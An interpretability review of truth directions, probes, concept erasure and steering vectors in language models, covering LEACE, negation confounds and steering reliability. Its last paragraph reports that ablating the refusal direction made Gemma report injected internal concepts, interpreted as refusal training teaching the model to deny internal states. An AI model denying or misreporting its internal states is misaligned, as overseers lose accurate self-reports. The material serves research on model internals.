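Testing a direction on data built differently can expose confounds that researchers didn't think to measure. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, and it also pairs two associated names. Truth and association always coincide in affirmative statements, as length and truth do in the fixed dataset, so no estimator can separate them. Adding "not" separates them, because "Paris is not in France" is false but still pairs associated names.

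Bürger and colleagues describe the activations with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Each activation is approximately

μ + τt_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic and type of statement. The general truth direction t_G follows truth. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P follows the product τp, which is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without its "not". It therefore follows association.

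Affirmative statements alone give the direction t_A = t_G + t_P, and negated ones give t_N = t_G − t_P. Their dot product is ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², so if t_P is longer than t_G, a mean difference fitted to affirmative statements will on average rank false negated statements above true ones. With equal numbers of both types, the t_P terms cancel and the mean difference is 2t_G.

In Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a truth direction fitted to affirmative statements (t_A) had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, a near-complete reversal. The general truth direction (t_G) reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between t_A and the direction fitted to negated statements (t_N) was −0.415, so if t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction (t_P) are perpendicular, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

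Whether a direction tracks the named concept can change as a network is trained. *Represented but misread* (2026) measures separation as the gap between the mean scores of true and false statements, in standard deviations. For probes trained on simple statements and tested on negated ones, the gap was −1.28 in the base version of OLMo 2 and −1.43 in the base version of Apertus. For probes trained the same way after fine-tuning, the gaps were +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus.

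Bao and colleagues tested in eight Llama models whether truth probes track truth or something correlated with it. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probes.

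Transfer only needed an AUROC above 0.5 to count as successful. If transfer succeeded or failed at random, a model would pass on at least four of six topics about a third of the time. Failing on all six is more informative because it suggests that the direction reliably ranks negated statements in reverse. The trend across models is plausible, but the counts alone don't show how well the directions transferred.

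Bao and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together and tested them on other kinds of text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to statements joined with "and" or "or", exam questions, trivia, and questions about a supplied passage. In one test, the model answered 55.3% of trivia questions correctly. Keeping only the answers that a probe classified as true, 80.3% of the total, raised accuracy to 64.1%. These figures imply that the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones, so the direction measures something relevant to truth in these answers but is a weak filter for errors.

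### Validity, plausibility and the choice of labels

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid. People tend to judge arguments with believable conclusions as valid, and language models have the same bias.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of this bias in the models' activations. They used 1,280 arguments, covering 64 combinations of premises, ten sets of terms, and conclusions that were true ("plausible") or false ("implausible"). In a separate task, the models judged the conclusions on their own. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B judged validity with these accuracies:

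| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

One study computed mean-difference vectors for validity and plausibility at the last token before the answer. In the layers where these vectors could control the model's answers, the cosine between them averaged 0.48 to 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. For two control concepts, harmlessness and whether one term is more general than another, the cosine with validity never exceeded 0.17 in absolute value. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a higher cosine between validity and plausibility went with a stronger bias. In some late layers, adding the plausibility vector also changed validity judgements, and adding the validity vector changed plausibility judgements.

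The groups were based on each model's own answers, so the "valid" group contained every argument the model called valid, including its mistakes. I calculate from the accuracies in the table, and the 42% of arguments that are valid, that about 70% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 35% of those it called invalid. With correct labels, both shares would be 50%. Using the model's labels therefore confounds the validity direction with plausibility. If the directions for actual validity and plausibility were perpendicular and equally long, this confound alone would produce a cosine of about 0.48 between the measured validity direction and the plausibility direction.

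However, the labels can't be the main explanation. When the models reasoned step by step, the bias nearly disappeared, so their labels nearly matched the correct ones, but the cosines stayed about as high. The overlap could also come from a shared sense of correctness, since calling a claim "valid" or "true" expresses approval of it, and neither control task involves such approval.

Testing whether a model represents actual validity requires correct labels. The model's own labels are more relevant to explaining its behaviour, because they show what distinguishes the inputs it treats as valid. The choice hardly matters for simple facts. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) used models' yes-or-no answers as labels for truth, and nearly all of those answers were correct.

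Even with correct labels, a direction fitted to simple facts may track what people commonly believe rather than what is true, because language models learn from human writing, as Bao and colleagues point out. Testing this requires widely believed falsehoods. TruthfulQA has plenty of them, but the difference in style confounds the test.

### When one direction is too few

Bürger and colleagues found that two directions capture most of the variation related to truth. They averaged the activations for true and false statements within each topic and applied principal component analysis. Affirmative statements had one dominant component, and adding negated statements produced a second. Adding "and" and "or" statements or German translations didn't produce a third. The general truth direction still separates true from false on its own, but negated and affirmative statements need slightly different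 thresholds. A classifier that also used the direction from negated to affirmative statements correctly classified 93.8% of the role-play replies.

Yu and colleagues looked for cones of truth directions. A cone contains every combination of several perpendicular directions with non-negative weights. They searched for directions that turned a "no" into a "yes" when added and a "yes" into a "no" when removed, while leaving unrelated outputs alone. They then tested random combinations from each cone. The table shows how often these switched the model's answer:

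| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the larger models, many directions can switch the answers. The search rewarded any direction that changed "yes" to "no", including those that affect only the choice of answer word, so this result doesn't establish that truth has five dimensions. Perpendicular directions also needn't represent separate features, because their scores can be correlated, as they are in the product-review example. For the same reason, we should be cautious about the retest of Burns and colleagues' method, which found more than 20 perpendicular directions with similar accuracy.

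Vicidomini argues that representing truth takes more dimensions when a model hasn't learned the facts. The evidence is the gap in AUROC between a single direction (the first principal component of the pair differences) and a logistic regression probe. The single direction scored 0.938 and the probe 0.989 on well-known facts, compared with 0.792 and 0.854 on more obscure ones, and 0.638 and 0.841 on a mixture of obscure facts and TruthfulQA.

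But a logistic regression probe is also a single direction. It can outperform the principal component by cancelling unrelated variation, as the filter does for the reviews, or by exploiting the longer, hedged answers in TruthfulQA. The gap therefore shows that the two methods found different directions, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions truth has. The reversal on negated statements is much stronger evidence for a second dimension.

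### Other layers and other examples

A concept direction belongs to a particular layer. In the 14 models Vicidomini studied, truth was easiest to read at a layer between about 36% and 63% of the way through the network. Yu and colleagues, using a partly different set of models, switched answers most reliably at 60–75%. Bao and colleagues found one layer in Llama-3.1-8B that separated true from false statements well across topics, but in Llama-2-7B only the statements about Spanish translations had a clear best layer.

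*Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which an image network's vectors for the same concept in different layers are inconsistent, so explanations based on them can conflict. It also shows that a concept vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image. If the example images always show stripes in the centre, the vector may represent stripes in the centre rather than stripes in general.

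The choice of examples can matter just as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same networks using different sets of labelled example images and got very different explanations. They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. If a network's activations predict "bedroom" more reliably than "lamp", the network probably doesn't recognise bedrooms by their lamps.

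## Which direction changes what the model does?

Erasing a concept from embeddings provably requires removing the mean difference between the groups. Steering has no equivalent proof, because its effect depends on what the later layers compute, but most experimental evidence favours the mean difference over regression weights there too.

### What erasure has to remove

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear predictors have nothing to use exactly when all groups have the same mean embedding. In that case, no weights w improve on a constant guess under any convex loss. (A loss is convex if its value at an average prediction is never higher than the average of its values. Squared error and logistic loss are both convex.)

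One half of the proof follows from that definition. For any linear predictor w·x + b, replacing each prediction with its group's average, w·μ + b, doesn't raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. If the groups share the same mean μ, the new predictions are all the same number, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

For the other half, suppose the means differ and start logistic regression from the best constant guess, with w = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is then −Cov(x, y) = −π(1 − π)Δ. This isn't zero, so moving w slightly along Δ lowers the loss.

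An edit that replaces x with Px + b changes the mean difference from Δ to PΔ. It therefore erases the concept exactly when PΔ = 0. The smallest such edit, a rank-one edit, measures each embedding with one vector v and subtracts a multiple of another vector u:

x − (v·x)u.

The mean difference becomes Δ − (v·Δ)u, which can be zero only if u lies along Δ. So whichever direction v we use to measure the concept, we have to subtract along Δ. An orthogonal projection measures and subtracts along the same direction, so the only one that works is the projection that removes Δ.

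In the product-review example, Δ = (2, 0) and the filter, the direction that predicts sentiment best, is (1, −0.8). Projecting out the filter leaves a gap between the group means of 1.25:

| Edit | Remaining gap | Best linear accuracy | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 95.2% | 0 |
| Project out the filter | 1.25 | 68.0% | 0.83 |
| Project out the mean difference | 0 | 50% | 2 |
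| LEACE | 0 | 50% | 1.36 |

One workaround is to train a new probe after each projection and project out its weight vector too, until no probe succeeds. For the reviews, a second round would remove the only remaining dimension, along with all information about length. But a single projection along the mean difference erases sentiment and leaves the second coordinate intact.

For graded scores, the vector to subtract is c, the covariance between the embeddings and the scores. Least squares returns w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, so w is zero when c is zero.

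### Why LEACE measures with the filter

The theorem leaves the measuring vector v open. Belrose and colleagues choose it to change the embeddings as little as possible on average. For two groups, their formula reduces to

x − [w·(x − x̄) / (w·Δ)] Δ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern, the direction in which embeddings move when the concept changes. Because the filter and pattern directions differ, the projection is oblique rather than orthogonal.

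For the reviews, this replaces the first coordinate with 1 + 0.8x₂, its best estimate from the second coordinate alone. A long positive review at (3.2, 1.5) moves to (2.2, 1.5). Projecting out the mean difference while keeping the overall average in place would move it to (1, 1.5), which also discards the first coordinate's information about length.

LEACE's oblique projection makes a smaller edit than the orthogonal projection because it moves the reviews onto a sloping line that follows the correlation between the coordinates, and most reviews are closer to that line. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of the space it projects onto, but erasure doesn't require that particular space.

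The same LEACE edit minimises the average squared change under every inner product, so the choice of units doesn't matter. Belrose and colleagues point out that three earlier methods, including projecting out the mean difference, give the same guarantee with suitable settings. They report that LEACE's smaller edit preserves a language model's performance on other tasks substantially better.

### What erasure leaves behind

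The guarantee covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose one group has scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a threshold at zero still sorts four of the six scores correctly. A nonlinear classifier can also use differences in spread or shape between the groups. Later layers of a network are nonlinear and could turn such differences back into a difference in means, so Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to every layer in turn.

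Sampling error is a more practical problem, because the guarantee holds only for the data we used to estimate the means. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 50 examples per group, the estimated mean difference had a cosine of 0.62 with the true one. Projecting it out leaves 79% of the true gap, and a linear classifier could still classify over 99.99% of new inputs correctly. Even with 5,000 examples per group, a linear classifier could reach 74% accuracy after the projection. To check an erasure, we need to train a new probe on examples we didn't use to estimate the edit.

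### Why adding the mean difference should steer

Suppose a later layer computes r·x from the activation x, with unknown weights r. If we add the mean difference Δ to every negative example, the average of r·x changes from r·μ₋ to r·μ₊, whatever r is. Δ is the only vector that does this for every r, so it is a sensible choice when we don't know how the network uses the concept.

A step along the filter doesn't guarantee this. Suppose we scale the filter for the reviews so that adding it to the average negative review gives it the same filter score as the average positive one. The step is then (1.22, −0.98). A layer that uses only the first coordinate would receive 61% of the intended change, and a layer that estimates length from the second coordinate would treat the review as shorter.

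The argument applies only to averages and linear computations. The mean difference also includes every confound that separates the two groups, so adding it changes them too.

### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark ran an early comparison of how well different truth directions steer a model. They first looked for the activations that affect a model's judgement of a statement. They gave LLaMA-2 a prompt ending in the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and copied in single activations from a run where "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so Marks and Tegmark used these for the rest of the study.

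They fitted directions to five sets of text: statements about which country a city is in, the same statements plus their negations, statements that one number is larger than another, the same comparisons plus "smaller than" statements, and text with no truth value that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. They compared the mean difference with logistic regression and, where the data included opposites, with Burns and colleagues' method for finding truth directions without labels.

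In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the methods transferred to other datasets about equally well. For example, every probe trained on the combined number statements was more than 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the mean difference did worse than the other methods. Adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer. The directions for likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as those made up of negated statements.

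The steering test used statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured the change in the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE". An effect of 0 means no change. An effect of 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently true as it does real true ones, or the reverse. Each cell gives the effect for the mean difference, then for logistic regression:

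| Training text | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| Larger than | 0.71 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
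| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

With directions computed from true and false statements, the mean difference had a larger effect than logistic regression in 14 of 16 cases. The gap was wide in the 13B model and small in the 70B model, where logistic regression had the larger effect in the other two cases.

Part of the gap between 0.77 and 0.13 may come from step length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For the mean difference, the resulting step is Δ. For regression weights, the step is only the component of Δ along them, with length ‖Δ‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. If the model's response depended only on movement along Δ, the effect would shrink by a factor of cos²θ, and an angle of 66 degrees would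 account for the whole gap. Comparing the directions at several step lengths would show how much of the gap is due to direction.

Classification accuracy poorly predicted how strongly a direction steered the model. Probes trained on the combined number statements classified translations more accurately than probes trained on the "larger than" statements alone, but in the 13B model the mean-difference direction from the combined statements had a much weaker effect.

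The directions from likely and unlikely text give the strongest reason to doubt that these vectors are truth directions. Their mean difference made the 13B model treat false statements as true with an effect of 0.70, although the training text had no truth value. For the Spanish translations, truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so a probability direction can move the answers in much the same way as a truth direction. The test also used only affirmative translations, in which truth coincides with association between the two words. The second row of the table is somewhat reassuring, because training on negations, which largely cancels association, increased the effect of the mean difference in all four columns.

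Sample size can also affect these comparisons. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), for example, builds both mean-difference and probe vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative generated texts. With so few examples, a difference in how well the two vectors steer the model may be due as much to sampling error as to the difference between pattern and filter.

### Swapping components of injected concepts

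*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares a mean-difference direction with a ridge direction by swapping values between examples instead of adding a vector of arbitrary length. The researchers reuse their 500 injected concepts, split into those Gemma 3 27B usually detects and those it usually misses.

The experiment splits each concept vector into its component along a chosen direction and the residual, then replaces one of these parts with the same part of a random concept from the other group. If detection depended only on the chosen direction, swapping that component would reverse the results, and swapping the residual would have no effect.

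| Concepts | Direction | Detected before | Component swapped | Residual swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | Mean difference | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Usually detected | Ridge | 65.3% | 49.6% | 31.6% |
| Usually missed | Mean difference | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |
| Usually missed | Ridge | 9.2% | 17.9% | 36.0% |

Swapping the mean-difference component had more effect than swapping the ridge component in both groups, even though the researchers had fitted the ridge direction to predict detection rates. We would expect this from the theory of pattern and filter, because a ridge residual still contains part of the mean difference, just as the reviews kept a gap of 1.25 after we projected out the filter.

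The two swaps again differ in size. On average, swapping the mean-difference component moves a vector by ‖Δ‖, while swapping the ridge component moves it by only ‖Δ‖cos θ.

Swapping the residuals left after removing the mean difference gave a more surprising result. These residuals have the same mean in both groups, so by the LEACE theorem no linear predictor can identify their group better than guessing. Yet swapping them lowered detection by 22 points in one group and raised it by 24 in the other. A single linear score followed by a threshold could produce some of this change, because the swap breaks up pairs of component and residual whose combined score had only just passed the threshold.

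Another test is harder to explain with a single direction. The researchers took pairs of concepts, A and B, and steered with both A − B and B − A. A detector that responds to high values along one line should respond to at most one of these. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of usually detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of usually missed ones. After removing the mean difference, the researchers also found three perpendicular directions that each triggered detection. The mean difference therefore affects detection but is only part of the mechanism.

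### Detecting a property without controlling the behaviour

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

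The mean difference between invented and real entities also separated the questions perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often. A second detection direction, built from the output vectors of words such as "Unfortunately" and "The", reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% without making the model refuse questions about real entities.

The experiment shows that a model can contain information about a property without using it in the way we would like. It doesn't show that mean differences are bad at steering, because the two groups differed in whether an entity exists, while Galeone and colleagues wanted to change refusal behaviour. A fairer test, like Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, would contrast questions about invented things that Gemma refused with similar questions that it answered.

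Galeone and colleagues measured the cosine between their word-based detection direction and a refusal direction, both built from output vectors. It was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They interpret this as a consistent geometric signature of the gap between detection and control.

The word lists may explain this consistency. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", but "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the output vectors of different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The overlap would also explain why the cosine was almost identical before and after instruction tuning. The cosine between the refusal direction and the mean difference, −0.06, isn't affected by this overlap.

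The researchers warn against using the cosine to predict whether a behaviour is steerable. In their example, a model habitually wraps JSON output in formatting marks. A single direction, built from the output vectors of two tokens, both detected the habit and removed it in every test. But a mean difference between activations with and without the marks was nearly perpendicular to that direction, so the cosine was near zero even though the behaviour is easy to control.

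Galeone and colleagues also propose rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. This test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In their smaller trial, the rotated direction produced refusals for 18 of 20 invented entities and the unrotated direction produced 17, so there is little evidence that the rotation itself helps.

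### Predicting when steering will fail

A mean difference that works on average can still push individual answers the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed a mean difference for each of 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of answers, and tested it on 500 other questions. Adding it made the intended answer less likely in about a third of all cases, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

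Two properties of the training data predicted which behaviours were easier to steer. One was directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual pair differences and their mean. The other was the gap between positive and negative examples along the mean difference, measured in standard deviations. Behaviours with higher values of both tended to have larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

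Vector length accounts for part of the link between agreement and effect size. When pair differences disagree, they largely cancel, so their mean is short. In the most steerable datasets, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the mean difference, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. Braun measured effects per multiple of the mean difference, so the behaviours with low agreement also got smaller steps. Step length alone can't so easily explain why more answers moved in the wrong direction.

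Directional agreement was less useful for choosing prompts. Braun compared seven ways of building the contrast, with and without instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. Instructions and examples greatly increased agreement, but no type of prompt consistently produced better steering than the others. One likely reason is that using the same instruction adds the same change to every pair, which increases agreement even if the changes related to the behaviour differ between pairs.

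Separation along a fitted probe is even easier to misread. Braun found that Fisher's discriminant fully separated positive and negative examples even for behaviours that were hard to steer. With 1,000 training activations in 4,096 dimensions, it would do so for almost any labels. Separation along the mean difference is less likely to occur by chance.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes methods that discard inconsistent pairs before averaging or limit the influence of very long differences. It also describes methods that learn the vector by optimising the model's output directly. Learned vectors can give stronger control, but they take more computation and are harder to interpret. Discarding pairs could make a behaviour look more uniform than it is, so the test set should include the kinds of input that were removed from the training set.

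### Does successful steering reveal the model's own representation?

Many different directions can change a behaviour in the same way when added to an activation. Researchers often argue that a direction with this effect must be how the model represents the behaviour, but that doesn't follow. Suppose the later layers respond only to movement along a vector r of length 1, and let u₁ and u₂ be vectors of length 1 perpendicular to r and to each other. Adding r + 2u₁ or r + 2u₂ moves an activation equally far along r, so both steer equally well. But the cosine between them is only 0.2, and each is 63 degrees from r.

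Braun's prompts similarly produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on the types of prompt. Yet these vectors steered about equally well on average, and mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. They weren't interchangeable, because they didn't always help with the same questions.

The result also depends on the multiplier applied to the direction. In Galeone and colleagues' formatting experiment, a multiplier of 2.5 did almost nothing and 3.5 worked every time. For refusals, the best multiplier was 15 for Gemma, 5 for Qwen and 1 in absolute value for Llama. Two directions compared at one multiplier could therefore rank in the opposite order at another. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detection followed an S-shaped curve along the mean difference, reaching 50% only when the researchers added about 1.15 times that difference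 to the average missed concept.

Larger steps also do more damage. When Galeone and colleagues pushed Gemma too far, it repeated the word "Paris". *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of ways to adapt language models, reports that the range of usable steering strengths is often narrow, and that one common mean-difference method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 2–4%. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites evidence that stronger steering reduces performance more, and that steering vectors look less effective under stricter evaluation.

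If adding a steering vector fails to change a behaviour, that doesn't prove the model lacks a representation of it, because adding a constant vector is only one kind of intervention. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists methods that move activations along curves or adapt the strength to each input, and one of these might change the behaviour when a constant shift doesn't.

Random directions of the same length are a useful control. None of the 100 that Galeone and colleagues tried changed the formatting, so their chosen direction didn't work just by disturbing the model. But random controls can't rule out a confound, as the likely-text directions show, so we also need to measure other behaviours.

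In the introspection study, researchers removed the mean differences between harmful and harmless requests from Gemma's activations, an edit that normally suppresses refusal. The share of injected concepts that the model reported rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Removing random directions of matched size mostly produced no improvement. The researchers conclude that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having internal states. If so, the vector known as the refusal direction also affects what a model reports about itself.
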